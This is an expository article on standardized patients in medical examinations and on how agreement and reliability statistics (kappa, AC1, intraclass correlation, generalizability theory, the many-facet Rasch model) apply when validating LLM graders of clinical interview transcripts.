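# Standardized patient ratings and the validation of LLM graders for clinical interviews: reliability, rater drift and what carries over

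## Standardized patients, clinical interviews and the scoring chain

A standardized patient (SP) is a person trained to portray a clinical case in the same way for every candidate, and often to score the candidate afterwards. Medical schools and licensing bodies use SPs to teach and test skills that written exams test poorly, such as taking a history, performing a physical examination or talking to a frightened patient. If every candidate meets the same patient, differences in their results should come from the candidates. Researchers have spent some forty years testing how far this holds by measuring how faithfully SPs perform their cases, how accurately they record what candidates do, how well raters agree, and how ratings shift over time.

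Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now score transcripts of the same interviews. Developers usually validate such a grader by comparing its scores with those of human raters, using statistics borrowed from the older research. Only some of those statistics keep their meaning when the rater is a model, and identifying them requires understanding how a human score is produced.

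### From the programmed patient to the licensing examination

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first SP at the University of Southern California in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to several earlier episodes in his career. In one, Barrows was managing the patients for a neurology board examination when a patient told him about a hostile candidate who had examined him roughly. In revenge, the patient had moved an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. This meant that a person could produce neurological signs at will, although a fair examination requires the patient to present the same signs to every candidate. Barrows then taught an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis based on a real patient. He also drew up a checklist on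 which McWilliams recorded what each student did.

Barrows and the education researcher Stephen Abrahamson published the technique in 1964 as the "programmed patient". Other medical schools complained to the university's dean about it. The present terms came later. *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a position paper from a committee of the German Association for Medical Education, uses "simulated patient" for teaching and "standardized patient" for examinations.

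SPs now work mostly in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that Ronald Harden and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Candidates rotate through timed stations and carry out a set task at each. Stations usually last 5 to 20 minutes (Baig and Violato, 2012, *Temporal stability of objective structured clinical exams*). Many use an SP, while others use a simulator or a written task.

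In June 2004 an examination of this type, Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), became part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the series of tests that state medical boards rely on when they grant a first licence. *The Introduction of Clinical Skills Assessment* (Hawkins, Swanson and colleagues, 2005), written shortly after the launch, reported that an examinee typically met 12 SPs at one of five regional centres and that the organisers expected about 30,000 examinees a year. Each encounter lasted 15 minutes, and the examinee then had 10 minutes to write a patient note, according to USMLE's *Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Content Description and General Information* (2015). The examination had three components: communication and interpersonal skills, spoken English, and an "integrated clinical encounter" that covered data gathering and the note. Examinees had to pass all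 three to pass the examination.

Testing stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. On 26 January 2021, USMLE (2021) announced that it had stopped work on a modified version and had no plans to bring the examination back. Officials on a USMLE (2021) podcast said that no single factor led to the decision, and mentioned the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the test's value. SP-based testing continues elsewhere in American medicine. For example, *Assessment Briefs* reports that the National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners was piloting an SP examination with central scoring at eleven colleges in 2025.

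### One interview, link by link

In an invented station, the script describes a 58-year-old man who for three weeks has felt pressure in his chest when he climbs stairs. The pressure spreads to his left arm and stops when he rests. His father died of a heart attack at 52. The standardized patient may volunteer only the pressure and the stairs, and the candidate has to ask for the rest.

The candidate asks what has brought the SP in, how long he has had the trouble and what relieves it. The SP answers that it goes away when he sits down and adds, against the script, that it runs down his left arm. The candidate asks about family illness. The SP says that his father died of a heart attack at 52, and looks at the floor. The candidate says "okay" and asks whether he smokes.

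After the candidate leaves, the SP fills in a form. It includes a checklist item, "Asks about heart disease in the family", marked done or not done, and a rating-scale item, "Responds to the patient's feelings", scored from 1 to 5. The checklist item concerns a fact about the interview. Most people would mark it done, though a strict scorer might object that the candidate asked about illness in general. No comparable fact settles the rating. An SP who heard the "okay" as gentle might give a 3, one who felt brushed aside might give a 1, and each could defend the score.

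The SP in this station has both portrayed the case and marked the candidate's performance, but an examination can separate these jobs. In the Canadian OSCE for international medical graduates that Baig and Violato studied, SPs only portrayed the case, and a physician marked each skill correct or incorrect. Step 2 CS at first gave SPs both jobs. They completed checklists for the history and the physical examination and rated communication and spoken English on scales. By 2015 physicians were judging the history from the candidate's own note, and the SP's checklist in the clinical component covered only the physical examination. A candidate who asked a good question but forgot to write it up might now get no credit for it in that component.

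The scoring chain has six links: script, portrayal, interview, record, score and decision. Errors can enter at any of them. A script may leave the SP without an answer to a reasonable question, or a checklist item may be ambiguous. To catch such faults, the Step 2 CS committees tested each new case on people who did not know it, and then in unscored stations during live examinations. An error in portrayal occurred in the invented example, when the SP volunteered a detail about the left arm. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* lists further sources of error, including SPs playing the same case differently, physical signs that do not belong to the case, fatigue, and breaches of security.

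An interview is a small sample of what a candidate can do. Someone who handles chest pain well may handle depression badly, which researchers call case specificity, and a single station cannot reveal this however well the SP performs. Errors can also enter when the SP fills in the form. Suppose one item is "Asks whether the pain spreads". The SP mentions the left arm without being asked, later remembers talking about it, and ticks "done". The slip in the portrayal has caused an error in the record that cannot be detected from the completed form.

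Scores also depend on severity, a rater's constant tendency to mark lower or higher than others. Hawkins and colleagues accepted that no amount of training would remove all differences in case difficulty and SP stringency. Step 2 CS therefore adjusted scores statistically, a procedure called equating, using separate video-based ratings by SPs from several centres. People also have to choose the pass mark, the last step in scoring, and one wrong tick changes the outcome only for a candidate close to it. For Step 2 CS, panels of faculty and clinicians reviewed sample encounters and gave opinions on the minimum acceptable performance.

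### Putting an LLM grader in the recorder's place

An LLM grader is a fixed combination of a model version, a prompt (the written instructions that accompany the transcript), a rubric (the scoring criteria) and settings. Changing any one of these makes a different grader. If it takes over the recording and scoring from the SP in the chest-pain station, the chain looks like this:

| Link | SP as recorder | LLM grader as recorder |
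|---|---|---|
| Script | Case and checklist | Same case; the checklist becomes part of the rubric |
| Portrayal | SP | SP |
| Interview | Candidate and SP | Candidate and SP |
| Record | SP's memory of the encounter | Audio, then a transcript |
| Score | SP's ticks and ratings | Model output under the prompt and rubric |
| Decision | Pass mark | Pass mark, possibly one that judges set with human scores in mind |

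Scoring from a transcript removes errors of memory but introduces others, including speech-recognition errors. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, describe a working version of the lower half of this chain at a Beijing teaching hospital. Speech-recognition software transcribed spoken interviews by 92 medical students. The model DeepSeek-V3 then scored each transcript on about 40 checklist items for information gathering and 10 criteria for communication, with 50 points for each set. The team had revised the prompt using earlier interview records, checked it on 30 others, and frozen it before the study began. Supervising faculty noticed occasional recognition errors, mostly in medical terms and rapid speech, which students had learned to correct by repeating the question. This works when a computer is listening and responding, but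 it would not help when software transcribes a conversation between two people afterwards.

A transcript also leaves out information. In the invented interview, it would include the word "okay" but not its tone or the SP's look at the floor, and it would show hardly any of a physical examination. This loss affects the rating of empathy much more than the checklist item on family history. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found that ChatGPT and Gemini agreed closely with a human rater on whether a student had obtained a given piece of history, and less closely on diagnostic reasoning, management planning and counselling. The missing sound and sight may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because those last three areas need more interpretation even from a full recording.

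Researchers still use LLMs to grade global qualities. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) tested four models on the Master Interview Rating Scale, a standard instrument for interviewing skill, against 174 expert consensus ratings. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* compared two newer models with a consensus of educators on a six-domain rubric. Replacing the SP with an LLM for such ratings loses the patient's own judgment as well as tone of voice. Hawkins and colleagues justified having SPs rate communication by arguing that the patient is the expert on how the candidate treated them. An LLM grader was not the patient, so its empathy rating is an estimate, from the words, of what someone else would have felt or judged.

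Replacing the patient is a separate change from replacing the rater, though many systems do both at once. The patients in the Beijing study were LLMs with synthetic voices, so its results reflect a new kind of patient as well as a new grader. Yanagita and Uehara (2026), in *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, changed the patient but kept human raters. Forty-eight Japanese students each interviewed a text-based GPT-4o patient and a human SP on the same two cases. Two specialists gave them a mean total score of 23.9 with the human SP and 22.7 with the AI patient. The specialists judged the human SP interviews from video and the AI interviews from chat logs, which may account for part of the gap. A grader validated on typed interviews with an AI patient still needs testing on spoken interviews with people.

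### Agreement, reliability, repeatability, accuracy and validity

Everyday speech uses these words almost interchangeably. A validation study cannot, because each answers a different question about the same set of scores.

Agreement means that two raters give the same performance the same score. Inter-rater reliability, in the sense most relevant to ranking, means that they separate the candidates in the same way. If one SP always gives exactly one point less than another, the two never agree, but they rank the candidates in the same order. The difference doesn't affect who wins a prize, but it can change who passes when the pass mark is fixed. The statistics in use combine agreement and reliability in different proportions. Repeatability is how closely a single rater's second scoring of a recording matches the first.

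Accuracy is closeness to a reference established independently of the rater. An SP and a faculty member watching through a window could both tick "Asks whether the pain spreads" as "done" when the audio contains no such question, because both remember the left arm being mentioned and wrongly recall a question about it. They would agree perfectly, and would probably give the same score again from memory, but both would be wrong. If an LLM grader also marked the item "done" because the arm appears in the transcript, a study that used the human ticks as its reference standard would count the grader as correct.

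Repeatability can also be high while agreement is poor. The *Science and Technology Daily* report *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (张, 2026) describes a Cambridge-led study in which three LLMs marked 761 undergraduate essays. When the researchers submitted the same essay at different times, the marks barely changed, but the models' marks matched the degree class awarded by the examiners only about half the time. Because examiners' marks are also judgments, the study measured how closely the models agreed with the examiners, which may differ from how accurate the models were.

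Validity concerns the conclusions people draw from a score. A perfectly accurate record of the questions a student asked one SP about chest pain may still be weak evidence that the student can take a history from real patients. *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* notes that consistent scores from practice software are evidence of reliability but do not by themselves establish validity.

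### What the score is for

How much error is acceptable in a score depends on how the score is used. When it is feedback on a practice interview, the student reads it, compares it with what was said and tries again. A wrong tick does little harm if the student can see which passage it came from, but students will learn to ignore a fault that the grader always misses.

An LLM grader can also provide a second opinion. The Cambridge-led team would let AI serve at most as a "second pair of eyes", picking out work where its mark differs widely from the human mark so that a person can look again. Close agreement with human raters is only partly desirable for this purpose, because a grader that shares the SP's mistake about the left arm will never flag it. But a grader that disagrees at random will waste the reviewers' time. A grader is useful here if its errors fall in different places from the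 human raters' errors.

Pass or fail decisions place the highest demands on a grader, because the score itself determines the outcome for the candidate. Gao and colleagues judged their grader suitable for practice and for collecting more samples of performance, but not for independent high-stakes decisions. The average difference between faculty and LLM totals was only about one point in 100. For individual students, though, 95 per cent of the differences were expected to fall between a faculty score about 5 points below the LLM's and one about 7.5 points above it. The middle half of the faculty scores lay between 91 and 95, so a student's rank in the class could depend heavily on which rater, human or LLM, did the marking. The ten faculty raters also differed in severity, which accounts for part of that 95 per cent range.

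## Statistics for agreement and reliability between raters

Two raters who score the same interviews can disagree in several ways. One may be stricter with everybody, the two may rank the candidates differently, or one may use a narrower range of scores. No single statistic responds to all of these differences, and some popular ones stay high even when one of the differences is severe. Anyone judging a validation study therefore needs to know which kinds of disagreement its statistic would miss.

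### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose raters A and B each score 20 interviews on a ten-item checklist, which gives 200 item scores from each. The invented results below are for two such checklists, an easy one on which candidates do nearly everything and a mixed one on which they do about half. The raters disagree on 20 of the 200 item scores with each checklist.

| | Easy checklist | Mixed checklist |
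|---|---|---|
| Both mark "done" | 172 | 90 |
| Both mark "not done" | 8 | 90 |
| Only A marks "done" | 10 | 10 |
| Only B marks "done" | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Percent agreement is the share of item scores on which the raters match, here 180 of 200. Everyone understands it, but two raters who ticked at random would also match on some items, and on most of them if both ticked "done" nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

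κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the raters ticked items independently, each at their own usual rate. On the easy checklist, each rater marks 91% of items done. By chance, they would both tick 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828 of the items and both leave 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008 unticked, a total of 0.836. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.39. On the mixed checklist, each rater ticks half the items, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

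Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem. When percent agreement stays constant, kappa falls as one answer comes to dominate. This matters because many papers translate kappa into words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the labels that Landis and Koch proposed, under which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The same 20 disagreements can get either label, depending on how many items the candidates got right. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

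The low kappa is more than an artefact, because the raters often disagreed about what students had left out. On the easy checklist, at least one rater withheld a tick on 28 items, but both did so on only eight. If the examination exists to find such omissions, these raters are poor at it. A grader that marked every item "done" without reading the transcript would agree with rater A on 91% of the easy checklist, one percentage point more than rater B does, but its kappa would be zero.

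One remedy is to balance positive and negative cases when designing the study, as *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises for researchers who can influence the mix. For a checklist, that means choosing transcripts in which candidates often missed the items. The resulting kappa applies to the chosen transcripts and would probably be lower among ordinary candidates, so the study should also report the proportion of ticks.

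Kappa also barely reflects differences in severity between raters. If A gave the tick and B withheld it in all 20 disagreements on the mixed checklist, A would award 110 ticks and B only 90, a difference that could fail some of B's candidates. Kappa would move only from 0.800 to 0.802. Comparing the number of disagreements in each direction, 20 against 0, would reveal the difference in severity.

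### AC1, Krippendorff's alpha and one set of ratings

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a coefficient less sensitive to prevalence than kappa. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a two-way choice, this term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters mark done. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term can never exceed 0.5. On the easy checklist, the term is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or 0.16, compared with 0.84 for kappa. AC1 is therefore 0.88, higher than the 0.80 on the mixed checklist.

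A drawback of this stability is that the grader marking everything "done" would score an AC1 of 0.90 against rater A, again slightly higher than rater B's. AC1 reasonably reflects how often two raters match when one answer is common, but is a poor measure of whether either of them can recognise the uncommon answer.

*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real validation in which two agreement coefficients differed widely on the same ratings. The paper studied consultation templates, the forms that a primary care doctor fills in when asking for a specialist's advice. An LLM judged whether the items in machine-written templates matched those in expert-written ones, and three physicians rated each of its matches as full, partial or wrong. The physicians' exact agreement was 86.9% and their AC1 was 0.904, close to the maximum of 1, but their Krippendorff's alpha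 was 0.612. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows for several raters and missing scores. By the convention the paper cites, an alpha of 0.80 or more indicates strong agreement and 0.67 to 0.80 supports tentative conclusions, so 0.612 falls below even the tentative range.

The likely reason is prevalence, since 94.1% of the physicians' verdicts on matched items were "full match". With so few partial and wrong verdicts, the ratings give little evidence of whether the physicians could tell a bad match from a good one. Calling 0.904 "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale would also be a mistake, because the scale's labels are for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

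A study can avoid most of this argument by reporting the four counts for each item. Readers can then calculate any of the coefficients and see how often the raters agreed about omissions.

### Ratings on a scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as just as complete a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa makes the penalty depend on the distance between the ratings. With quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a difference of one point, 4 for two points and 16 for four points. Linear weights would give a different coefficient from the same ratings, so researchers should choose the weights before they look at the data. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*, found in simulations that the method needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. An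 earlier estimate was 200. These are minimum numbers for a valid test and do not guarantee a precise estimate of kappa.

Quadratic weights also connect kappa to the statistics for total scores. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, cite a 1973 result by Fleiss and Cohen that kappa and the intraclass correlation are mathematically the same. They have therefore run analyses of variance on ticks coded 0 and 1, and reported the results as "generalized kappa's". This equivalence makes the prevalence problem less paradoxical. The coefficient is low on the easy checklist because the items vary so little that the raters have hardly anything to distinguish.

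### Intraclass correlation: consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates, so it depends on the candidates as well as the raters. Bloch and Norman point out that if every rater gives every candidate 9 out of 10, agreement is 100% and reliability is zero by definition. When candidates' scores all lie within a few points of each other, as in the Beijing study, the ICC will tend to be low even if the raters are careful.

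Three variances enter the calculation: V(c) for the candidates, V(r) for the raters' differences in severity, and V(e) for everything else, including a rater's particular reaction to one candidate. The two forms most common in validation studies are:

ICC(2,1) = V(c) / [V(c) + V(r) + V(e)]

ICC(3,1) = V(c) / [V(c) + V(e)]

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it falls when some raters score more severely than others. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, so these differences do not affect it. The 1 in each name means the coefficient describes the reliability of a single rater's score.

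An extreme example shows the difference. Rater A gives five candidates 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 points, and rater B gives them 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The Pearson correlation between the raters is 1, and so is ICC(3,1), but ICC(2,1) is 10 / (10 + 8), or 0.56. With a pass mark of 15, A passes four candidates and B passes two, which readers could not tell from the correlation alone.

The Pearson correlation also doesn't detect when a rater uses a narrower range of scores. If B had instead given 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, the correlation with A would still be 1, although B would separate the best candidate from the worst by half as many points as A does. ICC(3,1) would fall to 0.80. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) define consistency as the extent to which one rater's score equals the other's plus a constant,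 and absolute agreement as the extent to which the two scores are equal.

Whether raters are a sample from a larger pool ("random") or the only raters of interest ("fixed") is a separate question from how the ICC should treat differences in their severity. Many guides tell researchers to choose the form of ICC by the first question, and this has caused trouble. For example, *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* used ICC(3,1) because a specific set of operators would run the laboratory test under controlled conditions. But that formula removes any constant difference between the operators, and such a difference could move a patient into another risk category. The study also checked separately whether the risk category stayed the same, which would catch such a change.

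Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. An LLM grader frozen for one examination is closer to a fixed rater than any person is, but the human raters it is compared with are still a sample of the people who could have done the rating. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest the simpler routine of calculating both the consistency and agreement forms. Nearly equal values mean that the raters hardly differ in severity, but if the consistency value is clearly higher, they do differ and the paper should report both.

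Consistency alone is enough when the same raters score every candidate and only the ranking matters. Large SP examinations rarely use the same raters for every candidate. Several SPs play the same case in parallel, so a candidate who gets a strict SP scores lower than an equally good candidate who gets a lenient one, and this distorts the ranking as well as the scores.

### One rater or the average of several

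Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R(k) = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If a single rater's reliability (R) is 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.67 for the average of two raters and 0.80 for the average of four. The formula assumes that each added rater is as reliable as the others and makes independent errors, but repeated runs of one model may make the same errors.

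Readers will often need to work out a single rater's reliability from the reliability of an average. If a study averages three faculty raters and reports an ICC of 0.75, one of those raters working alone has a reliability of only 0.50. That is the relevant figure if the examination will use a single rater per station. Koo and Li say the form of the ICC should match the way scores will be produced in actual use, however many raters took part in the study. They also ask researchers to report which form they used and the confidence interval. Even with 30 subjects and three raters, the minimum they recommend, their sample ICC of 0.93 has an interval from 0.88 to 0.97.

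### Generalizability theory and case specificity

An inter-rater ICC indicates whether another rater watching the same interview would have given a similar score. A candidate also has reason to ask whether another examination, with different cases and different raters, would have led to the same result. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, addresses this question by estimating all the main sources of error in one analysis.

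In generalizability theory, a facet is a source of variation in the testing conditions, such as cases, raters or days. For an LLM grader, the prompt, the model and the run can also be facets. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects scores under varied conditions and splits their variance into components. A decision study, or D-study, uses those components to predict the reliability of an examination that nobody has yet run, such as one with more cases and fewer raters.

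In a simple G-study, every candidate meets every case. A candidate's average over all cases estimates their general skill, and a case's average over all candidates estimates how hard it is. The remainder is how far an individual score falls above or below what those averages predict. It mixes case specificity with rater error, and no analysis can separate the two if only one rater scored each encounter. Predicting how much a better grader would help therefore requires a second, independent rater for at least some of the encounters.

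Suppose such a study finds a person variance of 1, a person-by-case variance of 4 and a rater error variance of 2. The person variance is what the examination is meant to measure. Averaging scores over cases divides the person-by-case variance by the number of cases and the rater error variance by the total number of ratings. The coefficient is the person variance divided by the sum of the person variance and these two reduced error variances.

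| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cases, one rater per case | 1 / (1 + 4/10 + 2/10) | 0.63 |
| Ten cases, two raters per case | 1 / (1 + 4/10 + 2/20) | 0.67 |
| Ten cases, error-free grader | 1 / (1 + 4/10) | 0.71 |
| Twenty cases, one rater per case | 1 / (1 + 4/20 + 2/20) | 0.77 |

In a ten-case examination, a perfect grader raises the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.71. Better scoring can't raise it further because case specificity remains. Adding ten more cases with the ordinary, error-prone rater raises the coefficient more. The second and fourth designs both use 20 ratings per candidate, and the one that spreads them over more cases is clearly more reliable. To reach 0.80, an examination would need 24 cases with one ordinary rater each, or 16 with a perfect grader. An accurate grader therefore saves testing time, but a cheap grader might improve reliability as much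 if it lets a school afford more cases.

In the example, two raters who watch the same encounter share the person and person-by-case variance, so their inter-rater reliability is 5/7, or about 0.7. The reliability of a single case as a sample of the candidate's general skill is 1/7, or about 0.14. These values are realistic, since Bloch and Norman put typical inter-rater reliability at around 0.7 to 0.8 and inter-case reliability at 0.1 to 0.3. A study can therefore report excellent agreement between a grader and human raters even when the examination measures general skill poorly.

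The table includes only relative error, which affects how candidates rank when they all meet the same cases. A fixed pass mark requires absolute error, which also includes differences in case difficulty and rater severity. An unusually hard set of cases does not change the ranking but can cause a competent candidate to fail.

### Coefficients from real examinations

The intensive care specialists' examination in Australia and New Zealand is an example of high agreement with low reliability. Each candidate examines two real patients and discusses each with a different pair of examiners. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine … "Hot Case" examination*, analysed 592 of these encounters. Scores from the two examiners in a pair correlated at 0.91, while a candidate's scores on the two cases correlated at only 0.30. The reliability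 of the two cases combined was 0.42, and reaching 0.80 would take 11 cases with two examiners each.

By the same calculation as in the invented example, the published variance components imply that removing all examiner error from the two-case examination would raise its coefficient from 0.42 to about 0.44. Two features of the study limit the comparison with SP examinations. The examiners discussed their scores and could change them before recording them, which inflates the 0.91. Different candidates also saw different patients, so the large case component (63% of the variance) includes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard patient. Standardized patients remove much of that luck but do not reduce case specificity.

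Published coefficients for high-stakes OSCEs range from 0.48 to 0.93, according to *Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality of high-stakes objective structured clinical examinations*. One study it reviews followed a 25-station examination through eight cohorts of students and found coefficients from 0.48 to 0.80, with a median of 0.62, so a long examination evidently does not guarantee a high coefficient. The 0.93 came from an 18-station examination at six sites, in an analysis that did not include examiners as a source of variance. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* describes a model that also leaves out raters, for an SP examination with 124 trained patients. Its facets were station, site and test version. A model without a rater facet has to assign differences in rater severity to some other component, and the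 coefficient cannot show how much they contributed.

*Applying generalized theory* reports a French pilot study whose reliability coefficients are too high because of how they were calculated. The study had 73 students and three stations without SPs, with two examiners at each station. It reported coefficients of 0.59 for clinical checklists and 0.93 for generic skills such as communication, after dividing the residual variance by 5,256, which is the number of students times stations times examiners. But averaging reduces error only over the scores that one student receives, and here each student received six. Dividing by six instead lowers the coefficients to about 0.39 for checklists and 0.55 for generic skills. Even these are optimistic, because the two examiners at a station watch the same performance. Generic skills still have the higher coefficient, but the reported 0.93 is not evidence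 that three stations are enough.

The wrong coefficient can make scores look more reliable than they are. In *Assessing the Reliability of Performance Assessment Scores*, De Champlain, Gotzmann and Qin give an example in which 90 candidates each complete nine encounters. One examiner scores the first 30 candidates in all nine, a second scores the next 30 and a third scores the rest. Cronbach's alpha, the reliability statistic that most software prints by default, is 0.86. Yet in the G-study, examiner stringency accounts for 39.5% of the variance and true differences between candidates account for only 7.2%. Because a strict examiner's candidates all score low in all nine encounters, alpha counts differences between examiners as differences between candidates.

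De Champlain and colleagues report a generalizability coefficient of 0.57 for these data. Their variance components give that figure only if examiner stringency is left out of the calculation, so it describes how well the scores rank candidates who had the same examiner. For comparing candidates across examiners, the stringency variance counts as error, which lowers the coefficient to about 0.14. The same scores can therefore yield 0.86, 0.57 or 0.14, and only the last is relevant to whether a candidate would have scored higher with another examiner.

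Another drawback of reliability coefficients is that they change with the mix of candidates. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a candidate's score, is more stable and can also be calculated with generalizability theory. In the invented ten-case examination with one rater per case, it is the square root of 0.6, or 0.77 on a scale where candidates' true skills have a standard deviation of 1. Raymond, Swygert and Kahraman (2011), in *Measurement precision for repeat examinees on a standardized patient examination*, calculated standard errors for individual examinees' communication ratings in Step 2 CS. They compared about 60,000 people who took the examination once with 5,000 who took it again after failing. Repeaters often gained many points, which suggested that one of the two attempts had measured them badly. However, the two groups' standard errors were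 nearly the same over most of the scale, and the researchers concluded that unusually large measurement errors probably did not explain the gains.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A variance component measures how much a group of raters differ in severity, but it doesn't identify the strict ones or estimate what a candidate would have scored with a different rater. *Applying generalized theory* cites one study of over 10,000 students in which examiner differences reached 12% of the variance. It cites another of 190 students in which they reached 44% and could have changed the pass or fail decision for 11% of the students.

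The many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity estimate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set it out for several LLMs and human annotators who rated hateful comments. In terms of a clinical interview, the model is:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives candidate n a score of k rather than k − 1 on item i. On the right, θ is the candidate's skill, δ the difficulty of the item, α the severity of the rater, and τ the extra difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits. A strict rater has a high α, which lowers these odds by the same factor at every step.

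On a yes/no item of average difficulty, with τ at zero, a candidate one logit above the item has an 82% probability of getting credit from a lenient rater (α = −0.5) and a 62% probability from a strict one (α = +0.5). Once the model has estimated both raters' severities, it can calculate the score the candidate would probably have received from a rater of average severity.

This requires overlap in the data, with some raters scoring the same candidates or the same recordings to link the rest. If each SP plays one case for one group of candidates and no one else scores them, low marks may reflect a strict rater, a hard case or a weak group, and the model cannot separate these effects.

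The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict on every item. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by placing nine LLMs on a scale that human annotators had established. All nine assigned hateful categories more readily than the median human did. When the researchers let severity vary by item, 30 of the 90 LLM-item combinations departed significantly from the LLM's overall severity. The LLMs generally applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were more reluctant on the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Those figures should not be applied to medical interviews, but the same pattern could easily occur there. For example, a grader could be lenient on history items and strict on empathy, yet look well calibrated on the total.

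The step parameters reveal a fault that agreement statistics do not detect. On a scale that works as intended, each higher category requires more of the quality being rated, so the values of τ rise in order. On the item about violence, the LLMs' values were out of order, which means that at least one middle category was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed fairly well with each other on that item, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758.

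This model also cannot detect an error that all the raters share. If every rater in the chest-pain station wrongly credits the candidates with having asked whether the pain spreads, the model estimates a low δ for the item, as if nearly every candidate had remembered to ask. None of the raters looks lenient, because the model measures each rater's leniency relative to the others. To find the mistake, someone has to check the ticks against a recording of the interview.

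## How accurately standardized patients perform and record, and what training changes

Researchers have checked how accurately SPs perform the case and how accurately they record what the candidate did. An SP can be good at one and poor at the other. A performance mistake changes the transcript an LLM grader reads, while a recording mistake changes the human score that a validation study compares with the grader's.

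### Portrayal

Until the late 1980s, researchers largely assumed that SPs performed their cases accurately. Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, tested this assumption on 839 videotaped encounters from a final-year examination run jointly by the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University. Each case was based on a real patient, and faculty listed its essential features. Raters watched the tapes and scored whether the SP presented each feature correctly, skipping any that the student never asked about or examined. An SP's accuracy was the percentage of scored features that were correct.

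Standardized patients (SPs) averaged 90.2% accuracy in 1987 and 93.4% in 1988. In *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, Vu and Barrows (1994) cite these figures as evidence of what careful training can achieve. In 1987, 26 of the 49 SPs scored 95% or more, but seven scored below 75%, so over a quarter of the features that students uncovered with them were wrong. In Tamblyn and colleagues' 1991 article, which used data from both years, 11 of 88 SPs averaged under 80%.

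SPs had the most trouble with physical signs and emotions. They portrayed three quarters of the history features correctly in every taped encounter from 1987, but only three of the eight physical signs and six of the 14 emotional features. The numbers are small, but portrayal seems weakest in the features that a transcript leaves out. If an SP playing a depressed man sounds cheerful, a student may reasonably respond without much sympathy, and a grader that reads only the transcript will mark the student down.

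SPs at Southern Illinois, which had about ten years' experience with SPs, averaged 91.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% at Manitoba, which had none. Systematic errors, where the SP got a feature wrong every time, made up 22% of errors at Southern Illinois and 40% at Manitoba. These errors probably come from training, where the SP learned the case wrongly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Manitoba taped a random sample of students and Southern Illinois taped a convenience sample.

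Accuracy varied more between individual SPs than between the two sites, and training SPs together evidently doesn't guarantee that they will perform alike. When one trainer prepared two SPs for the same case, their accuracy differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about as much as when they trained at different universities (5.5 points). Two SPs at Southern Illinois who played the same diabetic patient scored 95% and 74%.

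Another limitation of Tamblyn's accuracy score is that it counts a correct fact as correct whether the student asked for it or the SP volunteered it. The SP in the chest-pain station who mentions the left arm without being asked would lose no marks for accuracy, although the slip makes the station easier. Tamblyn recorded volunteered facts separately and found that SPs playing the same case gave away different amounts, though differences between the students they met may explain part of this. As a result, the transcripts an LLM grader reads will include some answers to questions the student never asked.

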